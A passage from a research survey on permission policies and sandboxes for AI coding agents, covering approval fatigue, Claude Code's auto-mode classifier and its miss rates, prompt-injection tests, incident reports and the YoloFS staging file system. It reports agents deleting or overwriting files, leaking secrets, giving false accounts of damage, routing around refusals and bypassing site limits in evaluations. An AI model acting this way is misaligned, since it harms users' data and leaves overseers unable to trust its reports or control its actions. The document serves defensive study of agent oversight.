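| FreeBSD | 43 of 30,763 (0.14%) | 45% |

Across all four systems, about 0.6 per cent of packages used these interfaces directly. OpenBSD had the highest share, perhaps because pledge is simple, though OpenBSD's developers also care strongly about security.

Debian's figure overstates the number of different programs, since 97 of its 406 packages are versions of Firefox. On the other hand, some packages contain only documentation and need no sandbox, and the search did not cover SELinux or AppArmor policies, which administrators apply from outside the program. The last column is a generous measure of protection because it counts any package that relies on a sandboxed program, even for a minor function.

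About four-fifths of the Linux packages that used seccomp checked the arguments of system calls as well as their numbers. This suggests that the main obstacle for developers is starting to use seccomp, though it may only mean that the few who do are experts.

No package used Landlock for a real sandbox when Alhindi and Hallett collected their data in 2023. Coding agents have since started using it, so their developers have had few established examples to copy.

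Some programs also fail when an administrator turns a policy on. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *USEC*, describe a Dell storage program that would not start under SELinux because the policy blocked device files it needed. The Unix permissions were all correct, so an administrator would have had trouble finding the cause. Jiang and colleagues report that many companies leave SELinux off because of such failures and because it takes work to configure.

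### USEC: writing rules about resources

USEC is their alternative, a Linux security module that aims to make policies much shorter. SELinux's authors usually start from a program and list what it may access. A USEC rule starts from a resource and lists who may use it. If a developer has defined the orders database's password file as a resource, a rule for it could look like this:

```
{ "policies": [{
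    "subject": { "name": "sales-harness" },
    "objects": [{
      "object": "orders-password",
      "operations": ["read"]
    }]
}]}
```

USEC denies access to every program that the rules for this resource do not mention. A single short rule therefore guarantees that only the harness can read the password, a guarantee that Smalley complained AppArmor could not give.

Jiang and colleagues report that USEC needs up to ten times fewer lines than SELinux for the same requirements. In their most striking example, controlling which apps may use a camera takes fewer than 20 lines in USEC and more than 300 in SELinux. The saving was smaller across a whole operating system, where the policy file shrank from 2.1 megabytes to 949 kilobytes and the rules that assign labels to files fell from 5,428 to 1,577. By early 2025, more than 8 million company computers were running USEC, so it is practical.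 Some of its developers work for UnionTech, which sells the operating system they tested it on.

Whether shorter policies contain fewer errors is still open, because Jiang and colleagues measured size, speed and compatibility but not errors. Wool's results offer some support for the idea, but the smaller rule sets in that study often protected simpler networks, so the results don't show whether stating the same requirement in fewer lines reduces errors.

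Wool's comparison of vendors also complicates the case for easier languages. Cisco's firewalls were harder to configure than Check Point's, but they had a median of 6 kinds of error, compared with 14 for Check Point's. Wool suggests that the difficulty encouraged administrators to keep their configurations small. The evidence is weak because the sample included only five complex Cisco firewalls, but people might write more rules than they can keep track of when the notation is easy.

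USEC's short policies can also leave gaps in protection. If no rule mentions a resource, USEC leaves the decision to ordinary Unix permissions, whereas SELinux denies a confined program anything that no rule allows. USEC's default prevents failures like the Dell program's, but a forgotten resource stays unprotected and nobody receives an error message. For example, a developer might protect the database password but overlook a backup copy, leaving the password exposed under a policy that looks correct. This default seems a poor choice for agents, which may search a whole disk while trying to fix a problem, unless a default-deny sandbox is also in place.

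### Settings files for coding agents

Coding agents add another kind of policy file that administrators can misconfigure. Companies that use Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, can put central rules in `managed-settings.json`. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot fetches this file when a user logs in and refreshes it every hour. For the settings it supports, the file overrides the user's configuration files.

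In August 2026, GitHub let companies vary Copilot settings by team. If a user belongs to several teams, Copilot applies the least restrictive value of each setting (GitHub, 2026). If an administrator adds a contractor to a team with strict settings but forgets that the contractor also belongs to a team with looser ones, the looser values apply, even though both teams' files are correct. GitHub limits this risk by letting teams change only the settings that the company has marked as overridable. In Cedar and Landlock, by contrast, adding a forbid rule or another ruleset, respectively, can only reduce access.

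A mistake in the file can also stop a policy from working altogether. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, reports that GitHub released a validator for these files on 25 September 2026. It quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced."

A validator can find a missing bracket or a setting that doesn't exist, but not a valid setting with an unintended effect. The contractor's settings would pass validation, and a Claude Code rule with a slash missing from its path presumably would too.

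Convective therefore recommends starting a new session after every change and checking which rules the agent has loaded. It also recommends a script that tries several forbidden actions and confirms that each one fails. The advice is sensible, though Convective sells such work, and the script can only test restrictions that its author remembered.

Convective gives no figure for how many settings files contained errors, and the rates for firewalls and Android apps are no substitute. GitHub could measure the simplest mistakes by counting the files that fail its validator. To measure the others, researchers would have to ask administrators what they meant each rule to do and compare the answers with what the agent enforces.

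## Experiments and surveys with people who write rules and answer prompts

In an experiment, researchers can give every participant the same goal and then test the policies they write, so they don't have to ask participants what they meant.

### Rules about files and rules about purpose

In *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011) asked 39 people to confine two programs on Linux. Most were IT students or members of a Linux user group or a security association, and a few managed Linux systems for a living. Each used SELinux, AppArmor and a newer system called FBAC-LSM, in random order.

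One of the programs was the Opera web browser, which had to be able to browse, download files and chat. The other was a Tetris game that the researchers had turned into a simulated Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a useful one. It tried to reach many files and services that a game doesn't need.

With the standard SELinux and AppArmor tools, a user runs the program and turns its logged behaviour into rules. AppArmor's wizard shows the proposed rules one by one and asks the user to allow or deny each. With FBAC-LSM, the user starts from the program's purpose. The user picks features such as "Web Browser" or "Game" from a list and fills in a few details, and the system supplies the detailed rules. In shorthand, a policy for Opera could look like this:

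```
program    opera
purpose    Web Browser    save downloads in /home/joe/downloads
purpose    IRC Client     (chat)
```

| Result | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who got a policy for Opera into force | 23% | 66% | 90% |
| Policies in force under which Opera still ran | 3 of 7 | 14 of 25 | 34 of 35 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| Risk exposure | 43.0 | 30.3 | 14.3 |
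| Minutes spent | 45 | 29 | 40 |

The usability score comes from a standard questionnaire on which scores below 50 count as unacceptable. Risk exposure is the number of sensitive resources the two programs could still reach, so lower is better.

Some policies failed because they were not enforced. Ten of 38 people wrote an AppArmor policy for Opera but left it in a mode that only logs violations, probably without realising. FBAC-LSM enforces new policies by default, and every policy people wrote with it was in force.

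Participants made the most serious mistakes with the game. It misbehaved while AppArmor was recording it, so its harmful requests appeared in the wizard among the legitimate ones. Of the people who got an AppArmor policy into force, 74 per cent had allowed the game to read the system's file of scrambled passwords, and 68 per cent had given it unrestricted network access. Security professionals and Linux administrators were among those who noticed nothing suspicious. Some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, which probably explains why AppArmor took the least time. Rules by purpose avoid the problem of harmful requests mixed in with legitimate ones, because the program's behaviour doesn't influence the rules.

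FBAC-LSM's features depend on whoever writes their detailed rules. The "Web Browser" feature mistakenly gave access to Firefox's settings, so everyone who selected it for Opera got the same error. Among people who confined Opera with both FBAC-LSM and AppArmor, the AppArmor policies left slightly fewer resources exposed, but only 57 per cent of them let Opera run.

One of the researchers had created FBAC-LSM, which is a reason for caution, though they didn't tell the participants this and they scored all three systems with the same test program. The SELinux results are also incomplete. Seven virtual machines froze at start-up, apparently because of rules the participants had written, and the researchers left them out. Counting all the lost machines as failures would lower SELinux's 23 per cent to 18. An existing SELinux rule also stopped 22 people from writing any policy for the game, so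 the comparison of risk exposure covers at most 17 people. The difference between AppArmor and FBAC-LSM on Opera is better supported.

Somebody could prepare rules for an agent's common purposes, such as running tests or installing packages. It is harder to write rules for a purpose like "find out why the sales totals are wrong", because nobody knows in advance which files and tables the agent will need.

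### Experienced developers and seccomp

Even experts disagree on what a program needs. In their seccomp trial, Alhindi and Hallett paid the seven experienced developers about $250 each for a 90-minute session. The developers had to confine a program that checks whether a server is reachable and writes the result to a log. They could consult any documentation and talked through their reasoning as they worked. Afterwards they filled in a usability questionnaire and sketched their ideal sandbox.

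The six who produced a working filter all listed the system calls to permit and blocked everything else. They needed 8 to 30 test runs and added 19 to 298 lines to the 115-line program. Only one restricted the arguments of any call.

The filters differed partly because of oversights, such as forgetting the call for exiting after an error. But one developer deliberately permitted extra calls so that the filter would also work on other kinds of machine. That is a reasonable aim, so even a short program with fixed behaviour can have more than one defensible policy.

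### Rules that say "ask"

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested rule writing with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were *overreach*, Yan's term for actions that go beyond those tasks, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

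One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40 per cent of the overreach, compared with 60 per cent in the group that decided everything and 54 per cent in the group with the model. The difference from the group that decided everything was statistically significant, but the difference from the group with the model was not significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

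People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, so the rules settled few decisions. Among the people who wrote rules, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Users approved 133 of these when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but didn't reliably save time once the minutes spent choosing them were included.

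The rule writers also approved more of the overreaching prompts, 67 per cent compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided everything. Having written rules may have made them feel protected, but selection could explain some of the difference. Anyone who had chosen "never" saw no prompts of that kind, so the people still answering them were probably more permissive. Yan also assigned some late recruits to the rule-writing group without randomising.

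Some of this overreach was welcome. All 31 rule writers who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. The experiment therefore measures whether people held the assistant to its instructions, not whether they prevented harm.

### Attention to prompts

If most rules end in "ask", how well a policy works depends on the answers people give. In 2012, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user could cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched others install apps in a laboratory. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, gave the main figures in a talk. In the laboratory, 17 per cent of people looked at the permissions, and 42 per cent did not know that permissions existed. In the survey, 17.5 per cent claimed to look, so self-reports here agreed well with behaviour.

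Coding agents prompt users far more often. Developers and researchers use the term *approval fatigue* for the loss of attention as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on it with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. In each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

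Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through more prompts may already have been hastier people. The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, so a developer protecting real data might do better. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

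Records of real use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and they could be right nearly every time, since most commands are harmless. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Users can reject a plan over taste as well as safety, but they evidently object when they have something they can judge.

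Users also write rules that remove the prompts. As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allows some shell commands. Many of these rules permit any Python or Node script, so in practice they permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed altogether.

People allow more as they gain experience. The Decoder reported Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, which showed that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 to 9 per cent of turns. Experienced users may be replacing approval with supervision, but they may also just be giving the agent longer and harder tasks. Unlike approval, supervision may let the user step in only after the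 damage is done. Zhong and colleagues list automatic approval as a factor in 80 of their 290 reports of file misuse.

### What developers say they do

Researchers can use surveys to ask about habits that logs don't record, such as whether somebody read a command before approving it. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent also said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review.

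The figure for everyone else was 67 per cent, and the difference could easily be chance, so careful code review predicts very little about how someone handles permission prompts. The habit was least common for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21 per cent, and most common for access to the internet and connected services, at 36 per cent.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspect diffs, which show what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

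These answers describe people's habits, which aren't necessarily mistakes. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is sensible, and the survey had no question about which commands people had already allowed in their settings.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default. Around three-quarters said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after enough similar requests.

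Salerno and colleagues conclude that a harness shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue or time pressure.

About 62 per cent of survey respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 per cent said they would never grant root privileges. An administrator could write both limits as deny rules. Yet when Yan's participants had to commit to a rule about private information, only 10 of 35 chose "never". The two groups differ, since Yan excluded people who work in software, but a limit is easier to state in a survey than to apply to every later case.

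In the survey, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, while 13.6 per cent of Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command. A person can read a command carefully and still not recognise the danger, so the gap doesn't prove that people exaggerate. But survey answers can't substitute for a detection rate.

### Letting a model decide

Anthropic has responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. Claude Code used to ask before running commands or changing files, but in *auto mode* a model reviews the riskier calls instead. As of 12 November 2026, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted runs and agents built with Anthropic's development kit still start with manual approval.

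Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a harness that allows file reading, searching and edits inside the project without a model check. A *classifier*, a separate language model, evaluates most other calls, including shell commands and web requests. The user's narrow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends any rule that would let arbitrary code run.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and a customer's note in the orders table can't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier also can't tell whether a value in a call came from a query or the agent made it up.

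This design narrows the semantic gap for some commands. When the sales agent asks to run `pytest tests/`, the classifier's input includes any test code the agent wrote during the session, because the agent wrote it through tool calls. The input doesn't include code that was already in the repository.

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A *false approval* lets a dangerous call through, and a *false refusal* blocks a harmless one. Auto mode tries to limit both by working in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about the calls that the first has flagged, and can clear them. In March 2026, Anthropic published these error rates:

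| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals, in 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False approvals, in 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| False approvals, in 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On the 10,000 real calls, the second stage reduces mistaken refusals from about 850 to 40, but it also clears some dangerous calls that the first stage had correctly flagged. The 17 per cent is the most realistic estimate of how many dangerous actions are missed, because those actions came from real sessions. However, it represents only about nine missed actions, and the usual formula for sampling error gives a plausible range of roughly 9 to 30 per cent for the true rate.

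In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier might take this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

False refusals are less disruptive than they would be in a gate that just stops the agent, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user. The agent's workarounds can also be a problem. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests, then saw the agent carry on by a different route and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

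By August, Anthropic had newer figures for false approvals. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the testers' experiment, so it missed 11 per cent. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked it with harmful actions inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Part of the second test used attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. These rates come from different sets of commands, so comparing them with the March figures doesn't show whether the classifier has improved.

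The testers' experiment is the best direct comparison of people with a model:

```
both refused the command               137
only auto mode refused it              800
only the person refused it               6
neither refused it                     110
total                                1,053
```

Adding a person's approval to auto mode would have stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. If people's mistakes were independent of the classifier's, it should have stopped about 16. Some dangerous commands therefore seem hard for both people and the classifier to recognise. However, the experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a gate that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent.

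Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those where users approved actions manually contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against three Claude models. No attack succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average when the permission checks were bypassed, so the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without auto mode's classifier. The same test gives better evidence for model reviewers in general, because attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19 per cent of the time with full access and 5.8 per cent with a reviewer model.

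Auto mode did much worse on tasks designed to be ambiguous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment in which the agent was allowed to change some things but not similar things next to them. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81 per cent, and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. Some of these actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode doesn't check edits inside a project. Even among the actions the classifier is meant to judge, it missed 70 per cent of the unauthorised ones.

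The experiment used an earlier version of auto mode, and ordinary work presumably contains fewer traps than the experiment did. Still, a model seems far more reliable at recognising a command that would be dangerous in almost any setting than at working out which of two similar files the user meant.

The sales agent's request for the refunds table is of the second kind, because reading a table isn't dangerous in itself and whether the agent should read this one depends on what the developer wants. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Asking people less often should help them concentrate, but probably not enough, because the testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session. The prompt would also have to include something the developer can check, such as the table's name and the line of the script that led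 the agent to it.

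## What reports of damage by coding agents show

None of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's approval experiment ran, so the experiment could not show what damage such commands do when nobody stops them. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of software flaws.

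The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 are incidents (confirmed harm), 49 are exploits (demonstrated attacks), and 83 are weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated impact).

They labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an AI agent label all 290. They compared its labels with their own on the first 100 and reviewed its output by hand. They don't publish how often the labels agreed, so small differences between categories mean little.

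### What the agents damaged

The researchers recorded what happened in each of the 207 incidents and exploits and how it ended. Each row of this table leaves out reports that lacked the information for that row.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | overwrote files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Could the user recover? | easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |
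| When did the user notice? | immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| How did the agent respond? | carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |

In 42 per cent of cases, the harm reached beyond the project to system files, personal files or secrets. Agents often need access outside the project because package managers write to shared directories and programs read their settings from the user's home directory.

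The figures probably overstate how often users notice damage, because people can't report damage they never discover. The cases that users never noticed came from security researchers and typically involved credentials sent out silently.

### Overlapping causes

The researchers looked for causes in all 290 reports, and one report can have several.

| Contributing cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Any harness failure | 218 |
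| A guardrail failed | 147 |
| The policy on built-in tools did not cover the shell | 77 |
| A filter ignored the command's effects | 52 |
| The sandbox fitted the work badly | 41 |
| A fixed policy did not suit the task | 130 |
| Any model failure | 168 |
| The model chose a wrong action | 130 |
| The model did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| The model followed an injected prompt | 21 |
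| Any problem with user review | 105 |
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| The prompt was uninformative | 31 |

The totals for harness, model and user add up to 491 across 290 reports, or about 1.7 per report, because many reports involve more than one of the three. The harness was involved in 218 reports and the model in 168, so at least 96 must involve both. In many cases the model made a mistake and the harness failed to contain it, so these figures don't mean that harnesses cause three-quarters of the damage and models the rest.

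The 83 weaknesses may also inflate the harness figure, because some are complaints about settings that didn't work or requests for clearer prompts. But even if all 83 count as harness failures, the harness still contributed to 135 of the 207 incidents and exploits, or 65 per cent of the cases with demonstrated harm.

In 28 reports, the user's instruction was no longer in the model's input because the harness had shortened a long conversation to fit the amount of text the model could process. A better model would not solve this, but a rule in a gate would still apply, because the harness stores it outside the conversation.

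In some of the sandbox cases, users turned the sandbox off because of repeated offers to rerun blocked tests and builds without protection. In others, the sandbox stayed on while the agent deleted project files it was allowed to write.

### What the collection cannot show

The collection doesn't count sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't be used to calculate the risk of using an agent. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Copilot for 28, but the products differ in how many users they have and where those users complain. If, hypothetically, Claude Code had run 10 million sessions and Copilot 2 million, Copilot would have the higher rate, with 14 reports per million sessions compared with 9.7 for Claude Code.

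The same gap makes it hard to tell how much automatic approval adds to the risk. It contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, or 28 per cent. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. If that share were typical of all the products over the whole period, about a quarter of the reports would come from such sessions even if automatic approval added no risk. The two figures cover different products and dates, so this comparison doesn't show that automatic approval is harmless.

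Severe cases are also more likely to be reported. Somebody who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to write about it, so the true share of mistakes that cause permanent loss is probably well below 40 per cent. Many reports concern older models and harnesses, and the products have changed quickly since.

The collection is better evidence of the kinds of failure that occur than of how safe each product is. A developer can use it as a list of failures to test for, but not to decide which product is safest.

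### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues conclude that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to files, and that guardrails offer little help after the command has run. They propose YoloFS, a Linux file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The name refers to "YOLO mode", a common term for running an agent without approval prompts.

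The harness runs every command with YoloFS as its view of the whole disk. If a command writes to an existing file, YoloFS makes a copy and changes that. If a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks its path as empty but leaves the original on the disk. This is called *staging*. Partway through the sales agent's repair, the files might look like this:

```
path                 what the agent's commands find    what is on the disk
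build_report.py      staged copy 1                     original
data/2025.csv        nothing                           original
public/report.html   staged copy 2                     original
data/2026.csv        original                          original
```

Later commands work with the staged versions, so the agent can edit the script and then test it. When the agent finishes, the developer gets a list of the files it added, changed, renamed or deleted, and commits the changes to disk or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes. Here the list would include the deletion of `data/2025.csv`, which the developer might have missed in a command.

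YoloFS also takes a *snapshot* after each command and gives the agent a summary of what the command changed. If the agent notices a mistake, it can go back to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can return to them and the user can see what happened.

Git provides some of this, but only for the files it tracks in one repository. It also keeps its history in an ordinary directory, which an agent can delete.

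Staging can't reverse the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also has permissions. Each path can have one of five settings: allow, read-only, ask before writing, ask before any access, or deny. A path without its own setting takes that of the nearest directory above it:

```
/home/dev                 ask
/srv/sales-report         allow
/srv/sales-report/.env    deny
```

The last line is a kind of exception that Landlock can't express. When a command tries to use a path marked "ask", the kernel pauses the command and the user sees the path, the operation and the program's name. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access. The user can also turn an answer into a rule, which takes effect at the next access. Zhong and colleagues call this *progressive permission*, because nobody has to write a complete policy before work begins.

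These prompts give the user something to check, such as a request to read a private key during a build, which is more suspicious than the build command itself.

### Trials of YoloFS

The researchers built 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as running a formatter, also did hidden damage. In some projects the agent could find the harmful code in a readable script, while in others the code was several scripts deep or inside a compiled program. They tested four coding agents on each project, and also tested Claude Code with YoloFS added.

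Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Codex asked to rerun the commands outside its sandbox, but its prompt showed only the command, so the researchers did not count this as preventing harm. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks, although nobody had told it to look for destructive changes. In one, it found that a command for checking code style had deleted two files, judged this unusual, and restored the earlier snapshot.

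In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage as normal. One deployment script copied the source code to a new directory and deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but took it for part of deployment. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but the trial had no users and didn't measure how many would have. Each project had at most 41 lines of code, and longer lists of changes could be harder to review.

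A second trial measured interruptions on 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying a file or searching a directory.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Prompts per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex CLI | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

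YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's prompts without reducing its success rate, but only tied with Codex. A test program approved every prompt, so the trial measured how often the agents asked, not whether people would answer well. The researchers counted only the points where the agent had to wait for the user, so the count excludes the final review.

Claude Code's auto mode has since removed many of these prompts by other means, so the stronger reason to use YoloFS now is that it limits the damage when the classifier or a person approves the wrong command. YoloFS slows work only a little. In a test that involved building the Linux kernel, the main delay it added was 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

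### When undo works

With a reliable undo, a gate can safely let more commands run, because a wrong approval costs less. Overwritten and deleted files made up 83 per cent of the harmful operations in the reports, and staging could in principle have contained most of them. Whether a mistake is reversible is a separate question from whether the agent had permission, as Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, point out. They set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

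1. Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The person or program undoing the change already has the right to write that state back.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A staged edit normally meets all three. A leaked credential fails the third, because canceling and replacing it prevents further use but does not recover anything an attacker has already taken. YoloFS also doesn't control the network, so a command could send out any file it is allowed to read, which by default includes everything in the project.

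Restoring a file can erase changes that someone else has made since the copy was saved. Waghmare and Sufi had a second writer change a file after an agent's edit, then compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work. Merging the versions kept that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. They found the same problem with a database, where removing a table the agent had created also removed a row added later. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a check of the final state would not have detected the loss.

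Staging mostly postpones this problem. If the developer edits `build_report.py` on disk while the agent has a staged copy, committing the agent's version would presumably overwrite the developer's edit. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other tools.

Databases have an older method for jobs whose changes can't be held back until the end. In the *Saga* pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987, each step of a long job has a *compensating action*, such as a refund for a payment. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes agent systems that use the pattern, including SagaLLM, which has a language model write the compensating actions in advance. How well they work then depends on how well the model understood the original action. Even a correct refund doesn't give back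 the time a customer spent dealing with a wrong charge.

The agent's own memory is much easier to restore, because a harness can remove the latest steps from the model's input. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes this memory from the outside world, which a harness can restore only in part. A mismatch between the two can cause new mistakes. For example, if a harness restores the sales agent's memory to a point before it emailed the report, the agent may email the report again.

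Few agent systems can undo their effects on the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that even fewer could reverse a payment or deletion.

Actions on other people's websites are especially hard to undo. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real site. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

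For the sales agent, the developer could decide what to check in advance like this:

| Action | Can the developer undo it? | When to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the report script | yes, while the edit is staged | after the work |
| Delete a data file | yes, while the deletion is staged | after the work |
| Change a database row | yes, until the transaction commits | before it commits |
| Read a credential | no, only replace the credential | before the action |
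| Email the report | no | before the action |

Sorting actions this way requires judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 agent tools on a five-level scale, from no change to irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help, 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or be able to reverse it, and both can vary between companies.

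The ratings also didn't reduce interruptions. On 1,209 recorded agent runs without attacks, a gate based on them would have prompted for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. The gate requires approval for any action that can't be assumed to be fully reversible, so it can skip a prompt only where someone has already set up a way to restore the earlier state. When Waghmare and Sufi simulated backups for file changes, this removed only one prompt from those runs, because only one change met the conditions for a private backup.

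## Trials of policy languages built for agents

If nobody can undo an action, the gate has to check it against a policy before it runs. Christodorescu and colleagues give four reasons why operating system methods do not transfer directly to writing and enforcing policies for agents.

An Android developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and lists the permissions it needs, and an analyst can compare that list with the code. An agent has no fixed code, and no developer who lists permissions for a fixed set of tasks. Its only specification is the user's request, and the model in effect writes a new program for each request.

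The right policy also changes with the task, even within one conversation. When the user makes a new request, the harness could clear the agent's context and derive a new policy. This is safe, but the agent loses everything it has learnt. If the harness keeps the context, any text from strangers in it may influence the new policy.

It is also unclear where to enforce the policy. Operating systems have layers, so designers can put a check wherever requests carry the right information. SELinux checks requests to the kernel, while Android's permissions protect higher-level services such as the camera. An agent, by contrast, goes straight from a sentence to a tool call. The ceLLMate system checks the web requests that a browser agent's clicks produce, because a purchase reaches the shop as a recognisable request however the agent clicked.

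Finally, a model inside the trusted part of the system is probabilistic. Processors can mark memory so that its contents never run as code, and other defences rely on this protection working every time. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build provable defences on a component that works only most of the time.

These objections are more about who writes the rules and where to check them than about whether rules can work. The systems below mostly address them by letting a model help write the policy while ordinary code makes each decision. They differ in which facts their rules can use.

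### What projects ask of their agents

Many developers already write plain-language rules for coding agents in files called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness adds to the model's input. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 84 of these files from 64 popular public repositories for *ActPlane* and divided them into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 require, forbid or restrict an action, and the rest describe the project.

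| Evidence needed to check the rule | Share of 1,361 rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style | 17% | explain the reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | prefer one kind of variable declaration |
| One event | 29% | never push directly to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | run the full test suite before committing |

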